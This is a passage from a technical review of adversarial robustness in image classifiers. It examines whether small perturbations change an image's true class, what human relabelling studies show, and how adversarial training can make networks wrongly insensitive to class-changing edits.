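Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same. For synthetic pictures that match real ones perfectly, the fit gave E = 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which gives an accuracy limit of 89.8%. Getting close to that limit would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

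A limit below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the pictures themselves. To find out which, they examined the failures of their best network. Its accuracy was 93.68% on untouched pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, the latter a record at the time. Under attack, it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including about 630 that it must have got wrong even without an attack.

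Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of the 2,629 pictures and then the untouched version. They chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones.

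The invalid pictures fall into two groups. In 39% of them, about 280 pictures, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these "deceptive" because the attack had produced what looked like a clear example of another class, such as a dog in place of a horse. They call the remaining 61% "ambiguous" because the attack had blurred or warped the object until no class was clear.

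Only the deceptive pictures are good evidence of label-changing perturbations. They make up about 2.8% of the test set and about one in nine of the network's failures. These figures are much firmer than Fort's remark that attacks on the self-ensemble "not infrequently" changed what people saw, although they come from a different network and dataset.

Removing all 727 invalid pictures leaves 9,273, of which the network classified 7,371 correctly, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Keeping every picture but counting the deceptive ones as correct would raise it only to about 76.5%. Most of the failures remain under either method, and in most of those people could still see the original class.

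### How reliable are the labels?

The estimate comes from only three raters, who belonged to the team whose hypothesis they were testing and knew that the pictures had been attacked. Two raters make a majority, so two wrong guesses between "cat" and "dog" could cause an unclear picture to be counted as deceptive. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the pictures in a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

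The pictures were also unusually hard to label even before the attack. On average, the three raters labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, 25% below their accuracy on the untouched versions. They must therefore have mislabelled more than a tenth of the untouched pictures, so the attack can't be responsible for every invalid one. The study also didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so it is hard to know how many pictures were ambiguous because of the perturbation's specific direction and how many because of a general loss of quality in a 32 × 32 picture. This objection applies less to the deceptive pictures, because there is no obvious reason why random noise would make people choose the same wrong class as the network.

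Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and added the average number that the raters got right among the other 2,629, which gave 90.46%. Nobody checked the assumption. If people mislabelled 5% of the 7,371, the estimate would fall to 86.8%.

The figure of 79.49% is biased in the network's favour because the raters looked only at its failures. Removing some of these while keeping all its successes can only raise its score. If the network kept the original label on a picture that people would now label differently, that would still count as a success in the corrected benchmark.

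No independent team seems to have repeated the relabelling. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cite the 90% limit in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, but they tested people on a different kind of change. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and asked six people to choose among ten classes with no time limit. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy even with the strongest patterns, while most of the models tested got much worse. A change can therefore be obvious and still preserve the class, so asking people whether they notice a perturbation doesn't show whether it changed the label.

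### Human-level robustness as a ceiling

If some perturbations within the bound really change the class, a classifier that always agreed with people could not score 100%. Let h(x) be the label that people would give to a picture x. The robust accuracy of such a classifier would be

$$C(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

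The label-preserving view assumes that, for roughly 100% of test pictures, no perturbation within the usual bounds can make people change the label they give.

Each invalid picture that Bartoldson and colleagues found lowers the ceiling, because people would not label it y. C(8/255) is at most 92.7% if all 727 judgements are right, or at most about 97% if only the deceptive pictures count. The true ceiling could be lower than either figure, since an attack on one network finds only the perturbations that fool that network.

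Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the estimate of 90.46% measures how well people can still see the original classes in pictures designed to fool their network, not how well people would do if someone could attack them directly. The estimate also depends heavily on the network. Matyasko and Chau's raters nearly always still saw the original digit after an attack on an undefended network, so a relabelling study based on that kind of attack would have put human accuracy close to 100%. The estimate falls as networks become more robust, because the attacks that still work on them must change more of what people look at.

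The match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted limit of 89.8% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. That limit also assumes perfect synthetic pictures. For pictures as good as those from one of the best generators available to Bartoldson and colleagues, E rises to about 0.56, and the same straight line gives a limit of 84%. A second formula, fitted to more of their data, gives E = 0.52 even for perfect pictures, which puts the limit at about 87%. All these limits are extrapolated from networks with far lower accuracy. They make a limit below 100% plausible, but they can't show that invalid pictures cause it.

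Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. The apparent contradiction with the theorem that Yang and colleagues proved arises because the two results concern different classifiers. The classifier in the proof is built from the locations of all the original examples and gives each perturbed picture its original label, whatever the picture now looks like. A network that has learned to recognise dogs by their visible features will tend to output "dog" once an attacker has added enough of those features to a picture of a horse.

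Networks are still well below any of these ceilings. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey comes from *MeanSparse*, in which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained, without changing its weights. Before each activation function, they inserted an operation that replaces any feature value close to that feature's average with the average. They reasoned that an attacker can exploit small variations around the average, which carry little information about the class. This raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points, to 75.28%. The operation passes no gradient back for the values it replaces, so some of this small gain might come from gradient masking.

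### Slight preferences in forced-choice experiments

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have also run controlled experiments with many more people. Most of these test whether a perturbation influences people at all, which requires a much smaller effect than changing the class.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that limited further processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Elsayed and colleagues made the perturbations by attacking ten networks together, after adding a layer that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of vision. They allowed changes of 32/255, four times the usual bound for CIFAR-10.

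Perturbations could increase errors simply by making pictures harder to see, so the experiment included two controls. In the first, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the object, and it hardly affected the networks. In the second, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed to make networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

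In the second control, people chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. They also made more mistakes with the proper perturbations than with the upside-down ones. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and number of participants. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the proper perturbations and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may have caused some of these errors by covering useful parts of the picture.

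Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class, because someone with enough time would generally still see the original class. On this account, the brief glimpse caused the error and the perturbation remained label-preserving. They did show one exception, a cat that already looked rather like a dog and became more doglike even on long viewing. They noted a similar shift at 8/255, but they chose that picture as an illustration and did not use it in the experiment.

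Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might choose the more catlike of two omelette pictures, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class.

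| What people compared | Average preference for the predicted picture, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|
| A picture made more like its own class and one made less like it | 3 to 5 points |
| A picture perturbed towards a new class and one with the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Two pictures perturbed towards different new classes | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all four perturbation sizes. The preference grew with perturbation size but was detectable even at 2/255. At that size, in the third comparison, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

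We would see a rate of 52% if the perturbation determined 4 answers in 100 and people guessed the rest. Detecting such an effect takes hundreds of people, and it can occur without any of them thinking that the omelette is a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues also showed other participants single pictures and asked them for the class directly, and these participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The study is therefore good evidence both that people are sensitive to these perturbations and that the perturbations preserve the label.

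Forced choice can make people and machines appear to agree in other ways. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could predict the labels machines would give to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from people using features such as colour to make educated guesses among a few possible answers. Someone who has to label a patch of orange static as either "basketball" or "submarine" may well choose "basketball" without seeing a ball. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

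### Perturbations made with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects when they made perturbations with adversarially trained networks. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. With each version, they perturbed photographs from nine broad classes, either to remove the original class or to produce a chosen new one.

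They recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes. The team corrected the results for careless answers, using trials in which people only had to identify a plain circle or triangle. Follow-up tests with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

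People almost always gave the original class when the perturbations came from the ordinary network. They gave a different class about 90% of the time when the perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 30 and came from the network trained at a bound of 3. When the attack aimed at a chosen class, people gave that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, with the same limit on the change, had no such effect.

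An answer chosen 60% of the time from nine options is a much larger effect than a 52% preference between two pictures of omelettes. For many of these pictures, the most common human label had changed. Gaziv and colleagues also estimate that photographs in ImageNet are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2, so a perturbation much smaller than the distance between real pictures can change the class. This is direct evidence against assuming that a perturbation preserves the label because it is small compared with the distances in a dataset.

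However, a length of 30 is beyond the usual bounds. Each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changed every one of them by 4/255, the usual max-norm bound for ImageNet, the perturbation would have an ℓ2 length of

$$\frac{4}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 would have a length of about 12.2. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, would change each value by about 20/255, or five times the usual ImageNet bound.

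The weaker attacks are more informative about that bound. For the most effective network, the share of people choosing the target class passed 10% at an ℓ2 length of about 9. Every perturbation within 4/255 has a length of at most 6.1, so an ℓ2 budget of 6.1 includes all of them. Targeted attacks from this network would therefore probably change few people's answers at the usual ImageNet bound. A better-aligned network might find perturbations that this one missed. Gaziv and colleagues say their results give only a lower limit on how easily pictures can change class for people, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision.

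The usual bound is larger for CIFAR-10 (8/255) than for ImageNet (4/255), and CIFAR-10 images have about one-fiftieth as many colour values. A horse's head may cover only a few pixels in such a small image, so it is plausible that perturbations of 8/255 sometimes change the image's class, while perturbations of 4/255 rarely change the class of a large photograph. But no study has compared the two datasets with the same raters and comparable attacks, and the evidence for CIFAR-10 still comes mainly from the three people on Bartoldson's team.

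Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second copy of the robust network, trained from a different random start. People generally needed perturbations about twice as large as this copy did to abandon the original class equally often. So even for this network, many perturbations that changed a classifier's answer did not change the human label.

### Can a robust classifier stand in for human raters?

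If robust networks agreed closely enough with people, researchers could use one to check whether a perturbation had changed the true class. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how close that agreement is in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched for pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one classifying a picture as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car.

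They made the pictures by adjusting the inputs to an image generator, which kept the pictures looking like objects of some kind. They did not start from a photograph and limit the change, so their results don't show what happens within 4/255. Sixty people then labelled the 1,008 pictures by choosing between the two classifiers' answers, with ten people for each picture and no time limit.

On pictures made so that two classifiers would disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other raters predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the design, because on each picture exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person, so the average over all four has to be about 50%. The informative result is that none of the four did much better than the others.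 Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated raters whose answers came from one of the classifiers, and that classifier matched them about 86% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing another 17 robust models from RobustBench, which had played no part in making the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. The models' agreement with people was well above chance, which fits the finding that perturbations from robust networks often work on people. But a model that disagrees with a person on a third of these difficult pictures would be a poor way to judge whether an attack had changed the class. Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that higher robust accuracy went with closer agreement with people.

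## What goes wrong when a classifier is robust beyond the point where the class changes?

When a perturbation changes the true class but the classifier keeps its old answer, the usual robustness tests count the error as a success, and adversarial training can make such errors more likely.

### Different pictures with the same scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for such errors in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an invertible network, which turns the d numbers of a picture into d new numbers without losing information. Some of the new numbers are the class scores (1,000 for ImageNet), and the classifier ignores the rest. Because the network can be run backwards, they could combine the class scores of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and compute the picture that produces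 this combination.

The resulting picture looked like the one that had supplied the ignored numbers, but its class scores were exactly those of the other picture. The network classified ImageNet about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A gradient search also found such pictures for ResNet-152, which isn't invertible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard loss. Once a few features predict the label, using additional features hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to make the network learn them. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed its class. A standard network made no errors when the pixel was present but misclassified 73.8% of the digits when it was removed.

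Their definition set no limit on the size of the change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and colleagues objected that this makes the attack trivial. Given a picture of an 8, any other digit that the network already misclassifies as an 8 would count. Tramèr and colleagues instead require the altered picture to lie within a distance ε of a correctly classified original and get the same label from the network, while people assign it to a different class. That class must be one of the classes in the task, so a digit smeared into grey doesn't count.

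Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues linked the error to robustness in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which came out between these two papers. The most robust classifier possible gives the same answer to every input, so no attack can change its answer, but its answer also stays the same when the true class changes. A more realistic example is a network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes almost any perturbation smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can add the strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 at a brightness of 0.49. People see a 4 with some grey lines, while rounding erases the added strokes and the network receives the original 1.

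The 2019 paper also shows that ignoring part of the input can cause both kinds of error. Its toy classifier has to determine which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It measures the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can scale up the 10 ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still outputs "inner". An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can enlarge the ignored coordinates and shrink the others, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the output changes to "inner". If every attack has to end on one of the spheres, a tester who looks only for changed answers will find no errors from attacks that start on the inner sphere.

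### Why every bound leaves room for an error

Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a general argument about perturbation bounds. For a picture x with label y, they define the smallest class-changing distance as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here 𝒪 is the label people would give, and ⊥ means that they see none of the classes.

Adding a top stroke with an ℓ2 size of 3.5 turns the handwritten 1 into a 7. If no smaller change alters its class, ε* is 3.5. A haze that changes all 784 pixels by 0.2 leaves the 1 readable but has an ℓ2 size of 5.6, so in ℓ2 distance the 7 is closer to the original than the hazy 1 is. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, and misaligned otherwise.

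Now choose a bound for adversarial training.

- A bound of 3 covers neither change. A network can meet the training objective perfectly and still misclassify the hazy 1, which is a sensitivity-based error.
- A bound of 4 covers the stroke. A network that meets the objective has to output "1" for a picture that people call a 7, which is an invariance-based error.
- A bound of 6 covers both. The network now has to get the hazy 1 right, but it still has to get the 7 wrong.

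The argument is stronger for large bounds than for small ones. Any network that fully meets the objective at a large bound must make the invariance-based error, while a small bound only allows the sensitivity-based error, which a network might avoid for other reasons. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither error, but it would fail the objective at a bound of 4. So the trade-off comes from how the objective defines robustness, and it doesn't prove that a classifier can't resist both attacks.

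Photographs have the same problem. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, though random noise of that size is hard to see. They expect such cases in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

### Could a better distance help?

Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that matches human judgement, which could replace a misaligned ℓ2 norm, is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

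An aligned distance for digits and ten labelled pictures are enough to make a perfect classifier. The pictures are one example of each digit, and the classifier gives any new picture the label of its closest example. If the new picture is a 7, alignment guarantees that the example 7 is closer than the other nine. The same holds for every other digit.

Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and to 1 if it doesn't. But they wouldn't need this distance, because they could already classify every picture correctly.

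The lemma rules out only a perfect distance. Alignment is a very strict condition, since even the most badly written 7 has to be closer to every other 7 than to any 1. The lemma doesn't rule out a distance that is usually right about small changes to real photographs, which would be a large improvement on the max norm.

### Redrawing digits within the bound

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST. Their few-pixel attack limits how many pixels change, and it doesn't use any classifier:

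1. It compares a test digit, such as an 8, with training digits of other classes, after rotating, shifting, slanting and resizing them by moderate amounts.
2. It picks the closest one, perhaps a 3, and marks the pixels where the two differ by more than half the full range.
3. It groups the marked pixels into clusters and tries changing each combination of clusters.
4. It keeps the result that an image generator trained on digits rates as most plausible.

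The last two steps halved the size of the change. Successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

The simpler max-norm attack changes each pixel by at most ε, towards its value in a well-aligned digit of another class. One of the researchers also redrew 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced this bound.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Under the stated rule, an attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new class.

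| Attack | Share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few-pixel | 55% |
| Max norm 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Max norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Max norm 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Max norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these rates are probably a little high. For the few-pixel attack, the paper lists 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107. The 2019 paper, which describes the same study, gives 48 successes under the 70% rule, which brings the total to 100. The 55 may include every image whose most common label was new. For the automated attack at 0.3, the 2019 paper gives 14 successes, not 21.

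The success rate by hand jumps from 26% at a bound of 0.3 to 88% at 0.4 because the larger bound lets an attacker bring the new strokes closer in brightness to the old ink. At 0.3, an attacker can fade the old ink only from 1 to 0.7 and raise the new strokes from 0 to 0.3, so the old digit stays more than twice as bright as the new one. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and a person can easily read the new digit. The automated attack found well under half of the changes a person could make at that bound, so its success rates underestimate how many digits can change class.

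### How often the networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested six networks on the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers. The first column of figures below is the usual robust accuracy, scored against the original labels. The other columns show how often each network's label matched the new one people gave.

| Network | Robust accuracy, max norm 0.3 | Agreement, few-pixel | Agreement, max norm 0.3 | Agreement, max norm 0.4 |
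|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence against few-pixel attacks | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Analysis by synthesis, binary version | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, max norm 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 size 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The two networks with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 never matched human labels on the images redrawn within that bound. The binary version rounds its pixels, so it has the same weakness as the rounding network above.

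The comparison with the undefended network is less reliable. Only 21 images changed class at 0.3, so the network's 33% represents seven images. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel images and none of the max-norm ones. Compared with that network, analysis by synthesis and max-norm adversarial training look slightly better on the few-pixel images.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because it varies only the training bound. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture against max-norm attacks with bounds from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as the bound rose. Even networks trained at bounds below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The argument about ε* doesn't fully explain this, since a change of 0.1 should leave almost any digit readable. Training seems to make the network insensitive to changes well beyond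 those it was trained on. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it made more invariance-based errors at that size than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. On 100 of the handmade images, their network's agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3.

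### Certificates for the wrong label

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a set bound changes the network's answer for a given picture. In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a max-norm bound of 0.4. For 87% of test digits, no attack within that bound can make the network give a wrong answer, provided the original label is still correct.

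Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that hadn't changed people's answers. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 handmade images.

The proof is mathematically correct, and these scores follow from it. People relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changed its answer would score 63% on the first set and 12% on the second.

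The handmade digits also give an estimate of the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier that always agrees with people. At 0.4, this limit is at most about 12%, so the certified network can reach 87% only by disagreeing with people about most digits that an attacker redraws well. At 0.3, the limit is at most about 74%, but the adversarially trained network in the table scored 92%. With 50 handmade digits, the sampling error on these limits is five or six percentage points, too small to explain either gap.

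### Data with a known true class

These experiments are small because human labels are slow to collect. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by using data whose true class they could calculate. They studied graph neural networks, which classify an item from its own features and its links to other items, much as you might infer a paper's topic from its citations.

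One study used random graphs of 1,000 items in two classes, with links more common within a class than between classes. Knowing the rules that produced each graph made it possible to compute an item's most likely class after any change to its links. In one setting, adding three links to items in the other class changed the most likely class of 46.8% of test items. Earlier work had assumed that such small edits leave the true class unchanged.

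They then measured how much of each network's apparent robustness came after the class had changed. For one widely used type of network, the share was 30.3% when features alone gave little information about the class. If such a network withstood ten added links on average, about three of them would have been added after the class had changed, so withstanding them would not count as robustness. The share fell to 11.4% under a stronger attack, which changes the network's answer sooner.

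When the attack was strong, the networks ranked the same whether or not Gosch and colleagues counted this excess robustness. A standard benchmark may therefore overstate how robust models are but still rank them correctly. But the "true class" here is the most likely one under the rules that generated the graph, since people can't judge a graph by looking at it.

### Features that are too robust

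A network this insensitive can still classify ordinary test digits well, partly because the dataset has gaps. Yang and colleagues found that balls of radius 0.3 around MNIST training images of different classes never overlap. A network can keep one label throughout each ball without contradicting any training example, because the redrawn digits aren't in the dataset.

This explains how such a network can fit its training data, but not why the same robustness carries over to new digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features in the data, which predict the label in the dataset and survive perturbations large enough to change the class. One example is the number of pixels above half of full brightness. In MNIST, this number helps to identify 8s and hardly changes under a perturbation of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by its amount of ink.

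They built a toy model of this, and two of its features are enough to show the problem. Every input belongs to class z, which is +1 or −1. The feature "shape" equals z/2, and people classify the input by its sign. The feature "ink" is either +1 or −1, and it matches the class with probability

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

Suppose k is 100 in the real world, so ink matches the class 50.5% of the time and is almost useless for predicting it. Whoever collects the dataset removes unusual examples, which lowers k to 1.1, so ink matches the class 95.5% of the time in the dataset.

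If an input has shape +0.5 and ink +1, an attacker with a max-norm bound of 0.99 can lower shape to −0.49, and people will then put the input in class −1. The attacker can lower ink only to 0.01, so a classifier that uses ink alone still outputs +1.

| | Classifier using shape | Classifier using ink |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the dataset | 100% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy in the world at large | 100% | 50.5% |
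| Robust accuracy at 0.4, original labels | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.99, original labels | 0% | 95.5% |
| Worst-case agreement with people at 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

With a bound of 0.4, the classifier that uses shape ranks higher on the benchmark. The ranking reverses just above 0.5, where an attacker can first change the true class, so with a bound of 0.99 the classifier that is barely better than chance outside the dataset ranks higher.

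### What data augmentation mends

Data augmentation adds copies of the training examples, changed in ways the designer knows don't affect the class. In the toy model, the designer could randomise ink. Ink would then no longer predict the class, and no classifier could reach high robust accuracy at a bound of 0.99. That low score would be correct, because the class can change within that bound.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each digit before adding max-norm noise. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach at large bounds, and the networks' labels matched people's more often on the images redrawn at 0.4. But networks trained against large perturbations still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

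Augmentation removes some of the shortcuts that make excessive robustness possible, but the loss still uses the original labels. The designer also has to know which features are irrelevant and have a way to vary them. For example, rotating or shifting a digit hardly changes its total ink, so a classifier that relies on total ink could still do so after this augmentation.

### Beyond handwritten digits

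The evidence from human labels comes almost entirely from MNIST, at max-norm bounds of 0.3 and 0.4. On the scale used for photographs, these are about 77/255 and 102/255, ten to thirteen times the usual bound for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist such large perturbations. They expected the same trade-off on other datasets once networks became robust enough on them. They noted that some CIFAR-10 defences already aimed at 32/255, although earlier work had reliably fooled people with changes of 25/255.

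There is less evidence at 8/255. The deceptive pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found show that the class sometimes changes within this bound, but the network changed its answer on those pictures, as people did. Nobody seems to have counted how often a robust CIFAR-10 network keeps its old answer when people change theirs.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for invariance-based errors on ImageNet without bounding the perturbation. They start from a photograph of, say, a goose and move step by step towards one of a terrier. At each step they leave out the part of the move that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and add a small correction if that confidence drops. The final picture looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.

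For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final picture differed from the target photograph by an average of only about 12/255 in the max norm. Relative to the terrier photograph, it is a familiar sensitivity-based example, a slightly perturbed terrier that the network classifies as a goose. Jacobsen and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that, without a bound, the two kinds of error can be the same picture described from different starting points. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average difference was 190/255 (0.746) and some pictures kept traces of the goose, so by this measure adversarial training reduced the problem.

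A second measure gave the opposite result. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the starting photograph with pairs of final pictures in varying proportions and recorded the network's average confidence in the starting class. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for a ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for a vision transformer. Many of the blends show two or three overlaid objects, and no one labelled them, so it's unclear how many of the confident answers were wrong.

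Adversarial training can cause invariance-based errors near photographs, but it may well have the opposite effect far from them. Salvatore and colleagues found that, far from any photograph, the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in fewer directions when the network is more robust. This suggests that more robust networks accept fewer meaningless inputs overall.

### Large changes that keep the label

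Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. The reversed attack must change the picture by at least a given ℓ2 distance, and it follows the gradient to keep the network's original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, Borji used ℓ2 changes of up to 16, or about 74/255 per colour value if spread evenly. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label every time, with a confidence of almost 1.

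Borji mostly used other networks to estimate how recognisable the pictures were. A second CIFAR-10 network, not used in the attack, correctly classified 93% of the unaltered pictures and 48.5% of those with the largest changes. CLIP's accuracy fell to 24%. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy to 14.5%, so the attack left more of the original object intact than noise did, at least for that network.

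In a pilot study, five people also made 260 judgements. They recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures and 8% of those with the largest changes, though the second figure is based on only 12 judgements. In 83% of those 12, they chose "cannot tell". So most of the pictures aren't invariance-based examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires people to see a new class. They are closer to nonsense images that a network classifies with confidence. A classifier that can't answer "none of these" has to choose some class, so the clearer fault is its near-total confidence in that choice.

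Adversarial training didn't help. At the largest size, a network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks kept its label on every picture, as the undefended network did. Since the undefended network couldn't have done so more often, this comparison can't show whether adversarial training makes the problem worse.

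## How can training take account of changed labels?

At a perturbation bound of 16/255, an attack on a robust network can make a photograph of a frog look partly like a deer. Adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". Addepalli, Jain and colleagues give this example in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, and they also measure how doubling the training bound affects CIFAR-10 networks.

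| Training method | Training bound | Unaltered pictures | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training (PGD) | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training (PGD) | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Friendly training | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
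| Friendly training | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

The attack at 8/255 is AutoAttack, and the attack at 16/255 is another strong gradient-based attack. With ordinary adversarial training, the larger bound lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 16 points and raises accuracy under attack at 16/255 by 11 points. TRADES trains the model to bring its prediction on a perturbed picture closer to its prediction on the original, instead of using the label directly. With TRADES, the larger bound lowers accuracy on every test, including attacks of the size used in training.

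Changed labels may explain some of this loss, but adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under attack when every label is still correct. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study a model in which one feature carries the class and all the others are noise. Suppose the class feature is +6 or −6, there are 999 noise features with standard deviation 1, and the attack can move the class feature by at most 4.5. The attack then can't change the feature's sign, so the true class stays the same. With 50 training examples, their formula gives an error rate under attack of roughly 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training.

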